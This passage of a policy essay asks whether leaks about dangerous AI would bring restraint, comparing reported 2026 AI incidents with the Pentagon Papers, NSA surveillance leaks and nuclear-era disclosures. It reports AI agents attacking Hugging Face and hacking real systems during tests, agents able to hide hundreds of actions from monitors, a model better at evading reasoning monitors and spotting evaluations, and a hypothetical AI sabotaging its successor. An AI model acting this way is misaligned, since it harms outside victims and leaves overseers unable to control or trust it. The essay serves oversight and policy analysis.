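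The pause was also limited. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* specified that it did not cover all research or training, or any of the company's products. Still, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Staff who received a serious alert were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the June 27 decision to continue would have been much harder to make.

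OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs, and this is the best evidence that disclosure led to restraint. Anthropic might not have looked for months otherwise. At the end of August, after finding three incidents of its own, it said that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta also reported afterwards that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

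This worked because the two companies ran similar tests and could check for the same fault. Anthropic also risked little by looking, since OpenAI had already received the worst publicity. If a leak revealed that a rival's best model had hidden goals, a company could check its own models for them, but its logs might not show whether they were there.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and the accord

Officials moved more slowly than the companies. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about five weeks after the company admitted responsibility. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter with 16 questions. Press reports about the attack prompted Senator Richard Blumenthal to write to Altman the same day, according to his *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked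 OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models.

Hawley relied heavily on the METR and Redwood report, which suggests that outside investigators can give legislators information they can use. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he went further than the investigators by accusing OpenAI of knowing about the rogue behavior and letting the tests continue, a question they had not examined. OpenAI's own report is better evidence for that charge. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details, but Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from exceptions they marked, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Both could be right, since a senator may want details that a study of agents' behavior doesn't need.

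His subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, and he asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. OpenAI resumed its training the next day.

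Also on September 30, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Hugging Face disclosures may have prompted the investigation, but it could have begun before or after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer, and Boston 25 News' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites the New York Post as saying that it had been underway for months. The disclosures probably at least gave the agency better questions to ask. Its subpoenas in October sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety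 failures*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that same week under consumer protection laws.

These laws are poorly suited to the problem. The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices and can seek civil penalties, but consumer law was not written to decide whether a company may train a model. Companies can also be penalized under laws against deception for what they have told the public, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to disclose less. Two state laws written for frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, predate the incident, so they can't have been responses to it.

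The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he and the heads of six companies signed an accord that has the industry police itself and does not require anyone to slow down. Trump called it "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Blumenthal responded at a hearing the next day that companies could stop being morally bound. The summer's incidents probably helped bring about the accord, because Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax and had little other reason to host such an event.

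The same government had been firmer before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and had directed Anthropic to restrict two Claude models because of their hacking abilities. Both restrictions were temporary, but officials imposed them because of what they knew about the models, without a scandal to prompt them. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that the White House will know about dangerous systems before a whistleblower speaks, and it shows that officials with such knowledge don't always choose to race.

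On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. The two governments agreed to talk again by November and set no limits on AI development. The channel could matter in a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, where Chinese leaders have to judge an American leak by what the newspapers report. It is unclear whether the summer's disclosures led to the channel, because the summit also covered trade and military matters.

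### Little racing and some secrecy

No rival visibly sped up because of the news in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence against the view that disclosure makes rivals race, because the news revealed little new about what the models could do. Britain's AI Security Institute had already shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long hacking operations, and customers could use the model themselves. Rivals would learn much more from a leak about a secret AI that does the work of a whole research staff.

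The disclosures also advertised the technology a little. In the same post in which it admitted the attack, OpenAI described its models' hacking skills as state of the art and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a product for such teams. Hugging Face's report gave companies a reason to want more AI with fewer restrictions. Commercial models had refused to analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from criminals, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advised others to keep a capable model of their own ready.

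Secrecy is harder to tell apart from caution. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for it and stopped its own researchers from using the model. This was surely wise, but it left fewer people able to study the model, and Hawley objected that the outside investigators had not been able to question it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is clearer evidence of secrecy.

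OpenAI became more open in other respects. After Reuters revealed the wiki episode, it began publishing cases of misalignment regularly. In October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of its internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. So after the same series of incidents, OpenAI gave chosen outsiders more access and, in at least one case, treated its own staff with more suspicion. An AI company could easily settle into that pattern, which would make leaks rarer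 while still giving the public some information.

### When the company wants to continue

In every 2026 case, the company either stopped the behavior on its own or had not intended to continue it. For example, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The leak in *AI 2027* matters because OpenBrain's executives want to keep using Agent-4, and outsiders have to persuade them to stop. None of the 2026 incidents tested whether publicity could persuade executives who want to continue.

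The evidence also differed in kind from a memo about hidden goals. Hugging Face's own record of more than 17,000 events matched OpenAI's transcripts, so the argument was about blame and remedies rather than whether there was a problem at all, which is what people would argue about after such a memo. But stronger evidence of hidden goals would be harder to address with a repair. OpenAI could tighten its network and correct its training, while a company whose best model was secretly working against it would have no comparable fixes to announce.

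The known cases may also be unrepresentative. They come mostly from companies that searched their logs and published what they found, or from attacks that outsiders noticed. If another company had successfully hidden a worse incident, that incident would be missing from the record, and companies would look more forthcoming than they are.

The behavior of officials does carry over. Nobody seriously disputed the facts, the victim had been identified and the company had confessed, yet Congress took about ten weeks to hold this hearing and had passed no law by early December. It probably would not act faster on contested evidence unless that evidence frightened people much more. The hopeful view therefore seems to depend on having laws and agencies ready before the leak. The incidents also give that view some support, because three outsiders established a good deal in six days once they had the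 transcripts. An agency with the right to send such a team could at least use a leaked memo to decide where to look.

### Releases after the pauses

OpenAI resumed releasing models fairly quickly. It had begun offering GPT-6 Astra to customers on September 3, two days after OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it had given outsiders that was rated "High" for the ability to improve AI itself. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, this model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the reasoning and the actions.

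Competitors did not stop either. Amazon went ahead with Ergo the day after Anthropic announced its delay, as the racing models would predict when one developer slows down without an agreement.

On November 30, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence and proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would first have to prove that they can monitor their systems well enough. Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had released a model that was in some respects harder to monitor than its predecessor.

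## Leaks of secret war and surveillance programs

Presidents whose secret programs leaked have usually wanted to continue them, unlike OpenAI after its agents' attacks. Three American cases produced enough court rulings, laws and official reviews to show what publicity can achieve against a president who wants to keep a program going.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a secret history of how the United States became involved in the Vietnam War. According to Prados (2011), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*, 36 analysts produced 43 volumes with about 7,000 pages of narrative and documents, plus four volumes on diplomacy. Among other things, the study showed that the government had expanded the war through raids on North Vietnam and bombing in Laos without telling the public. Officials made only fifteen copies because, according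 to Famous Trials, a website about historic court cases, they feared foreign governments would stop negotiating in secret with the United States if the study came out.

Daniel Ellsberg, one of the analysts, secretly photocopied most of the study in 1969 with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. Ellsberg offered it to senators who opposed the war. When none of them would publish it, he gave it, except for the diplomatic volumes, to a New York Times reporter. The Times began publishing on June 13, 1971.

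President Nixon's administration went to court, and on June 15 a judge ordered the Times to stop publishing while he considered the case. On June 30, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The majority agreed only that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship before publication. Justice Potter Stewart thought some of the documents should have stayed secret, but could not say that publishing them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted for the newspapers and warned that the government might be able to prosecute them afterwards.

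Stewart's test would probably allow publication of the memo about Agent-4, since it is hard to see how reporting some odd test results could do immediate harm. The government would have a better case against publishing details of the bioweapons evaluations. Justice William O. Douglas also noted that the Pentagon Papers were all history, none of it more recent than 1968, whereas the memo describes a system that is still running. Even a temporary order against publication could matter a lot. The Times lost 15 days in 1971, and at OpenBrain's pace that is enough time for about two years of research.

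Ellsberg gave himself up. Time's *Pentagon Papers* lists the charges against him and Russo as eight counts of espionage, six of theft and one of conspiracy. Nixon feared that Ellsberg would leak more and wanted to discredit him, according to the Library of Congress' *Drawing Justice*. In September 1971 a White House unit known as the "plumbers" broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for damaging material.

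During the trial in 1973, the public learned of the burglary. It also learned that the government had recorded Ellsberg on a wiretap and could not find the records. The judge, William Byrne, revealed that Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman had offered him the job of FBI director. Byrne dismissed the charges that May because of the government's conduct. The dismissal was not an acquittal, and it left open whether the law allows anyone to leak secrets in the public interest. A jury later convicted Ehrlichman of conspiracy and perjury over the burglary, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. John D. Ehrlichman* (1977).

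The burglary also contributed to Nixon's resignation in August 1974. Two of the men behind it, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, later organized the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. John Dean, then the White House counsel, told the documentary series POV that the White House covered up Watergate mainly to hide the Ellsberg burglary.

The leak had much less effect on the war. Nixon had been withdrawing troops since 1969, and in May 1971, before the leak, about six in ten Americans told Gallup that sending them had been a mistake. In 1972 he bombed North Vietnam heavily and won re-election with 49 states. By June 1973 the last combat troops had left under a peace agreement, and that summer Congress cut off money for further American fighting in Indochina. The leak may have strengthened opposition to the war, but most of the causes of the American withdrawal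 predated it. If the White House had ignored Ellsberg, his disclosure might have changed very little.

### The wiretapping report

In the years after Watergate, Senate investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on American dissidents for decades. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which generally required the government to get an order from a secret court before wiretapping people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to bypass that court. The NSA could intercept international calls and emails if it believed one party had links to terrorism. It also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk.

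Some officials objected long before the public knew. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders concluded that part of the program had no adequate legal basis and refused to approve it. Bush renewed the program without their approval. When they prepared to resign, he agreed to changes, though most of the program continued. These officials had unusual leverage because Bush wanted their approval and was facing an election. OpenBrain's alignment researchers would have much less, since AIs do most of the company's research.

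James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times had the story before that election. Officials warned that publishing it would help terrorists, and the editors held it for more than a year. Risen then prepared to tell it in a book. The Times published the story on December 16, 2005, after Bush personally asked the publisher and the executive editor not to.

*AI 2027* leaves out the possibility that the Times would delay its story. In October 2027 the government would surely ask the paper not to reveal America's most important military secret to China, and the editors might well agree to wait a few weeks to check the evidence. The Oversight Committee could then vote on Agent-4 without public pressure. Sources can respond to such delays by going to other outlets. Edward Snowden later said he avoided the Times because it had held the wiretapping story.

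Bush confirmed the interception of international communications the next day and defended it as legal and necessary, but he did not mention the bulk collection of records. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation within two weeks. One source, department lawyer Thomas Tamm, identified himself in 2008. The FBI had searched his home, but prosecutors never charged him. Agents also searched the homes of former NSA employees who had complained about a different program to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002. Their use of a lawful channel had probably helped make them suspects.

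In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the wiretapping was unconstitutional. An appeals court dismissed the case the following year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. The program's secrecy thus helped protect it even after the Times had described it.

Bush moved the wiretapping under the secret court's supervision in January 2007. When the court proved stricter than he wanted, Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. The 2008 law added Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Under Section 702, the government can compel American phone companies, internet providers and email services to help (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). The 2008 law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation.

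Two years after the report, Congress had temporarily authorized much of what the Times had exposed, and after ten years Section 702 was still in force. The public did gain some protections, since the court now had to approve the program's rules every year and the government needed an order to target Americans abroad. But critics had mainly argued that the wiretapping was illegal, and the government could satisfy much of that complaint by changing the law. Officials in *AI 2027* similarly announce a committee in response to the charge that OpenBrain is out of control.

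### Snowden and the phone records

In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. The government would not confirm the report, some phone companies denied taking part, and the newspaper later admitted it could not establish whether two of them had. The collection continued, and members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

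Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied documents and gave them to journalists in Hong Kong. On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The collection of phone records was partly known already, but this time nobody could deny it. The next day, The Guardian and The Washington Post described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from internet companies under Section 702.

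President Obama first defended the programs and assured Americans that nobody was listening to their calls. Within weeks, prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He flew to Moscow, and Russia gave him asylum and later citizenship. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee claimed that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden and his supporters disputed its account, but the size of the collection made him much easier to portray as a traitor. An employee who leaked a single memo about Agent-4 would be harder to portray that way.

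The leaked order also let the courts rule on the program, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, could now show that the NSA had collected its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in the ACLU's case that Congress had never authorized bulk collection of phone records.

Officials had claimed that the surveillance programs helped disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can see classified files, examined this claim. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States where the phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and it recommended ending that program. That July it judged Section 702 valuable and mostly lawful, though it suggested some changes.

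Congress took roughly the same approach. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on June 2, 2015, ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those connected to specific suspects. The NSA abandoned this replacement program in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020. Surveillance under Section 702 continued and grew, from about 89,000 targets in 2013 to 246,000 in 2022, according to the government.

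Publicity ended the phone records program, which was the one the government could most easily do without. It collected the records of almost every American and produced little useful intelligence. Section 702 was officially aimed at foreigners, and *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the government credited it with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Agent-4 resembles Section 702 much more than the phone records program because OpenBrain's progress depends on it, which is a reason to doubt that a leak would stop it.

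### Section 702 in late 2026

Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 and again in April 2024, the second time for only two years. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year, about four times the 2013 figure. The government can also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with these targets. Lawmakers from both parties have tried for almost two decades to require agents to get court approval before searching for those messages.

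They still had no such rule when Section 702 came up for renewal in 2026. Congress passed two short extensions in April. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a mortgage agency, as temporary head of the intelligence community. The law expired in June.

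The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because the secret court approves the program a year at a time, and its existing orders were due to last until March 17, 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He wanted a prompt renewal because companies might start refusing to cooperate. The leading Democrats on the intelligence committees hoped to pass a renewal before the new Congress met, while Wyden and others insisted on a warrant requirement. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter from more than two dozen groups asking congressional leaders not to put Section 702 into the annual defense bill.

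More than 13 years after Snowden's disclosures, some important facts were still secret. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, discusses press reports about an unpublished surveillance court ruling. The court reportedly criticized agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The official count would omit such searches, so even a legislator who read every public report would have underestimated their number.

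| | Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Wiretapping report, 2005 | Snowden, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was secret | A history of decisions about Vietnam | Wiretapping without court orders | Bulk phone records; details of Section 702 and other programs |
| First official reaction | A lawsuit to stop publication | Bush confirmed and defended part of the program | Obama defended the programs |
| The source | Charged; a judge dismissed the case | Tamm searched but never charged | Charged; lives in Russia |
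| Courts | Let the newspapers publish | Dismissed a major challenge | Ruled bulk phone collection unlawful |
| Congress | Cut off funds for combat in 1973 | Authorized much of the surveillance | Ended bulk phone collection, renewed Section 702 |
| After two years | US combat troops had left Vietnam | A temporary law allowed much of the surveillance | Bulk phone collection was about to end |
| After ten years | The war was over, but the study was still classified | Section 702 was in force | The phone program was gone; Section 702 had nearly three times as many targets |

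### How secrecy changed after large leaks

Governments sometimes loosen secrecy rules after a leak. In March 1972 Nixon issued an order that let fewer officials classify documents and set timetables for releasing them. In 1974 Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act over President Ford's veto, allowing judges to check whether the government had classified a document properly. But the Pentagon Papers remained officially classified until the National Archives released the whole study in 2011, 40 years after the leak. Prados found that the government's arguments for keeping them secret had been "exceedingly thin even in 1971."

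The government responded more strictly to digital leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. In October 2011 Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that used classified computer networks to appoint a senior official to oversee their protection and set up a program to detect insider threats. A national task force wrote common standards, which from 2012 included monitoring users' activity on classified networks. The order barred these programs from seeking to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but the monitoring could still expose it.

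The order did not stop Snowden, who copied his documents after it came into force. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software at his site in Hawaii. After his disclosures, the NSA began requiring two people to be present when system administrators, the staff who run its computers, performed some sensitive tasks. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a plan to replace about 90% of those administrators with automated systems.

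Alexander's plan is probably the most worrying precedent for an AI project, because the agency responded to a leak by shifting trust from people to machines. An AI company could go much further, since its AIs could replace the researchers who read safety results as well as the staff who maintain the computers. Each leak would give managers another reason to automate, and automating would leave fewer people able to notice misalignment.

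In 2014 Clapper also barred intelligence employees from discussing even unclassified intelligence matters with reporters without permission. The Obama administration prosecuted about eight people under the Espionage Act for disclosures to the media, more than all earlier administrations combined. Manning received a 35-year sentence, though Obama released her after about seven years in custody.

But the government also became more open in some ways after Snowden. It began publishing yearly figures on surveillance, and the USA FREEDOM Act required it to release the secret court's important rulings or summaries of them. It told the public more while watching its own staff more closely, much as OpenAI did after the summer of 2026. Official statistics are a poor substitute for insiders who can speak, as the unlogged searches show, but they are much better than nothing. Without them, nobody outside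 government would know how much surveillance under Section 702 had grown.

### Secrets that never came out

Historians can study only the secrets they know about. Prados mentions that the State Department did its own secret review of Vietnam intelligence at about the same time as the Pentagon study. The State Department review never leaked, and hardly anyone has heard of it. Other, far worse secrets may have stayed hidden, so we can't tell from the famous cases how often insiders expose secrets out of conscience.

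In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes used three secrets that did come out, including the NSA's surveillance, to estimate how likely a participant is to expose a secret. Under assumptions favorable to the people keeping the secret, he put the chance at roughly four in a million per participant per year. At that rate, the yearly chance of exposure would be about 11% with 30,000 participants and about 0.02% with 50. The figures are very rough, because Grimes could not include secrets that nobody has exposed, and people differ greatly in what they will tolerate. A researcher who thinks an AI may kill everyone should be far more likely to speak than a clerk who handles phone records. But it would be hard for that to make up for having 50 participants instead of 30,000, and OpenBrain's project is moving toward the smaller number.

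Famous leaks probably achieved more than a typical leak does, because leaks that changed nothing are less likely to appear in history books. The Pentagon Papers are famous partly because of Watergate, and Snowden's disclosures partly because Congress passed a law in response.

### Abuses of power and technical dangers

Ellsberg, Tamm and Snowden revealed things that people had done. Any reader could compare the Verizon order with Clapper's answer to Wyden and decide whether Clapper had told the truth. Readers of the memo about Agent-4 instead have to interpret test results that even the experts inside OpenBrain disagree about.

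The remedies differ too. Congress could end the bulk collection of phone records by banning it, and that program's danger to Americans' privacy ended with the collection. If Agent-4 is misaligned, banning its use won't show whether it has already sabotaged its successor. It would also be hard to sue, because a gradual loss of control has no victim who can show they were affected, as the ACLU could.

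The dispute over the value of the phone records was somewhat closer to the AI case. Officials made a technical claim that the public could not check, and a board with security clearances examined the files and rejected it about seven months after the first disclosure. This is encouraging evidence that a leak can lead to an expert review that corrects officials. But the board was assessing past investigations from existing records. A board reviewing Agent-4 would have to predict the AI's future behavior, and Agent-4 might recognize the tests and hide what it would do.

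## Publicity and the nuclear arms race

Foreign governments building their own AI would also read a leak about OpenBrain. The nuclear arms race is the best record of how states react to such news about one another. In 1945, American scientists' warnings about the atomic bomb stayed secret, but over the next two decades the public learned of a planned American weapon, the Soviet Union's supposed strength in missiles, and the harm from nuclear tests.

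### Warnings that stayed secret in 1945

On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware." OpenBrain's alignment researchers are in a similar position, because they know of a grave danger that the public does not.

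The scientists expected other countries to learn the basic science within a few years, so they thought the way America first revealed the bomb mattered a great deal. If its leaders believed an international agreement was possible, the scientists recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island and offering to give it up, because destroying a Japanese city without warning would make that offer hard to trust. If an agreement seemed unlikely, they advised against even a demonstration. A race would start no later than the morning after it, and they thought it better for rivals to join "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork." Their report therefore supports the hopeful view of disclosure if rivals can make a deal, and otherwise the view that disclosure speeds up racing.

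James Franck, the group's chairman, took the report to Washington. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a Stimson aide falsely told him that the secretary was away, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Four physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither they nor the officials they advised seriously considered the report's ideas about international control.

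Leo Szilard, one of the seven, and 69 colleagues then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, 1945). Gest, who signed it himself, counted about 152 signatures on three versions of the petition (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). Compartmentation kept the number down because many of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). Military authorities also stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee, because it implied that a bomb was nearly ready.

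Szilard reluctantly sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, passed it along so slowly that it reached Stimson's office on August 1, five days before Hiroshima. Stimson's staff filed it. An officer later wrote that the question was already settled and that the scientists had been given their chance to express their views. After the war Groves had the petition reclassified as secret, apparently because it would reveal dissent within the project. The Franck Report came out in 1946, but censors had removed purely political passages, as Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

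Nobody can know what publicity would have done, but Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that the project had too much momentum by 1945. Franck and colleagues were certain that Americans, once they understood the bomb, would support any attempt to make its use impossible. In a poll taken on August 10–15, 1945, 85% approved of having used it on Japanese cities (Gallup 2005). People could approve of Hiroshima and still want a ban afterwards, so the poll doesn't quite test the forecast, but it gives insiders reason to doubt that the public will react as they do.

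Their forecast about rivals was better. Soviet spies had reported on the Manhattan Project for years, but Stalin made a Soviet bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin did not grasp the bomb's importance until then. This weakens Kokotajlo's argument that a rival with good spies learns little from disclosure, because a leader can ignore secret reports about a technology until everyone can see that it works. Hiroshima was not the only reason for Stalin's decision, since the end of the war also freed people and money for the Soviet project.

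### The hydrogen bomb on television

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it on September 23. American officials began to debate in secret whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In late October Oppenheimer and other scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program, recommended against a crash effort. They didn't know whether such a bomb would work. They thought a world with hydrogen bombs would be more dangerous for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because so many Americans lived in large coastal cities. They also said it could be a weapon of genocide.

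*The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how the public heard about the hydrogen bomb by accident. On November 1, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado appeared on a television program about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. He thought there was too little, and to show what scientists might give away, he said it was "top secret" that they were trying to make a superbomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hardly anyone noticed until The Washington Post put the story on its front page on November 18.

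Readers of the Post now knew how powerful a hydrogen bomb might be and could easily see why the military would want one. But the advisers' report, which argued that the bomb would leave Americans less safe, stayed secret until the 1970s.

Truman was furious and told Congress to stop its leaks. On January 31, 1950, he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and he secretly forbade officials to release anything more about it without his approval. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, had argued against the bomb that day. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman blamed Johnson's remark for getting people so excited that he had no alternative but to go ahead.

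Wellerstein takes this as evidence that the leak probably forced Truman to act. But Truman was talking to the project's leading opponent, and blaming an indiscreet senator was an easy way to end the argument. He also had strong private reasons to proceed. McMahon urged him to build the bomb in a top-secret letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, and the military wanted it too. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, a committee of three officials voted 2–1 in favor after discussing whether Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had just confessed to spying, had given the Soviets a head start. Truman would probably have made the same decision without the leak, though perhaps later and with less public commitment.

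The leak seems to have had little effect on the Soviet Union, where scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. Truman's announcement may have had more, since the Soviet government ordered faster work on its own design within a month.

### The Gaither Report and the missile gap

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a group of private experts, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, to study how to protect Americans from a nuclear attack. They finished a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Their secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), warned that America's bomber force might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. It recommended spending much more on missiles and building fallout shelters.

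Parts of the report appeared in the New York Herald Tribune on November 23, and The Washington Post published its main findings on December 20. Morton Halperin, in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961), concludes that both administration officials and members of the group apparently leaked it. Some journalists made the report sound worse than it was. Arthur Krock of The New York Times guessed that the group had recommended striking first, and corrected himself two days later. The Soviet premier nevertheless complained to Eisenhower in March about American talk of "preventive war."

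Vice President Nixon said the published accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report, according to minutes of the National Security Council. He saw little harm in releasing the report's recommendations, but thought it dangerous to publish its timetable of American and Soviet strength. Eisenhower released nothing, so the public had only the leaked version. *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S* (Gwertzman, 1973) reported the full release 15 years later.

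Officials learned very little from the leak. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, compared the report with what he had told senators in closed session that November and found almost nothing significant about Soviet capabilities that they had not already heard (Dulles, 1957, *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*). Eisenhower also had photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, which made him less worried than the group was. He couldn't use them to reassure the public without revealing the flights.

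Eisenhower also resisted the most expensive proposals. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1958) on January 16, the head of civil defense said that $22.5 billion worth of shelters might save 50 million people. The Secretary of State feared that "burrowing into the ground" would weaken the country's will to fight back. The Defense Secretary thought people would pay for shelters only if the administration gave them a terrific scare. Eisenhower did spend more on missiles, but Sputnik had already created pressure for that.

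The leak had more influence on the next election. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favored the Soviet Union. In late 1957 the CIA had projected that the Soviets would have 100 long-range missiles by 1960, and the Air Force had projected 500. By the end of 1960 the Soviets had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and they never had more than the United States during the supposed gap. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages."

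Day's *Of myths and missiles* points out that the CIA had no definitive proof until a satellite mission in late 1961, though by July 1960 Kennedy had seen better intelligence than he admitted. As president he still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The historian David Snead credits the Gaither group with influencing the policies of both Eisenhower and Kennedy. That influence is hard to separate from the effect of Sputnik, which everyone could see, and the leak may mainly have given Eisenhower's critics impressive evidence.

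A false alarm about a rival's AI could last longer. Satellites can count missile sites and photograph data centers, but they can't show how capable or trustworthy the models inside are. A company or government that was behind would have the same reason to exaggerate as Khrushchev did.

### The fishing boat and the test ban

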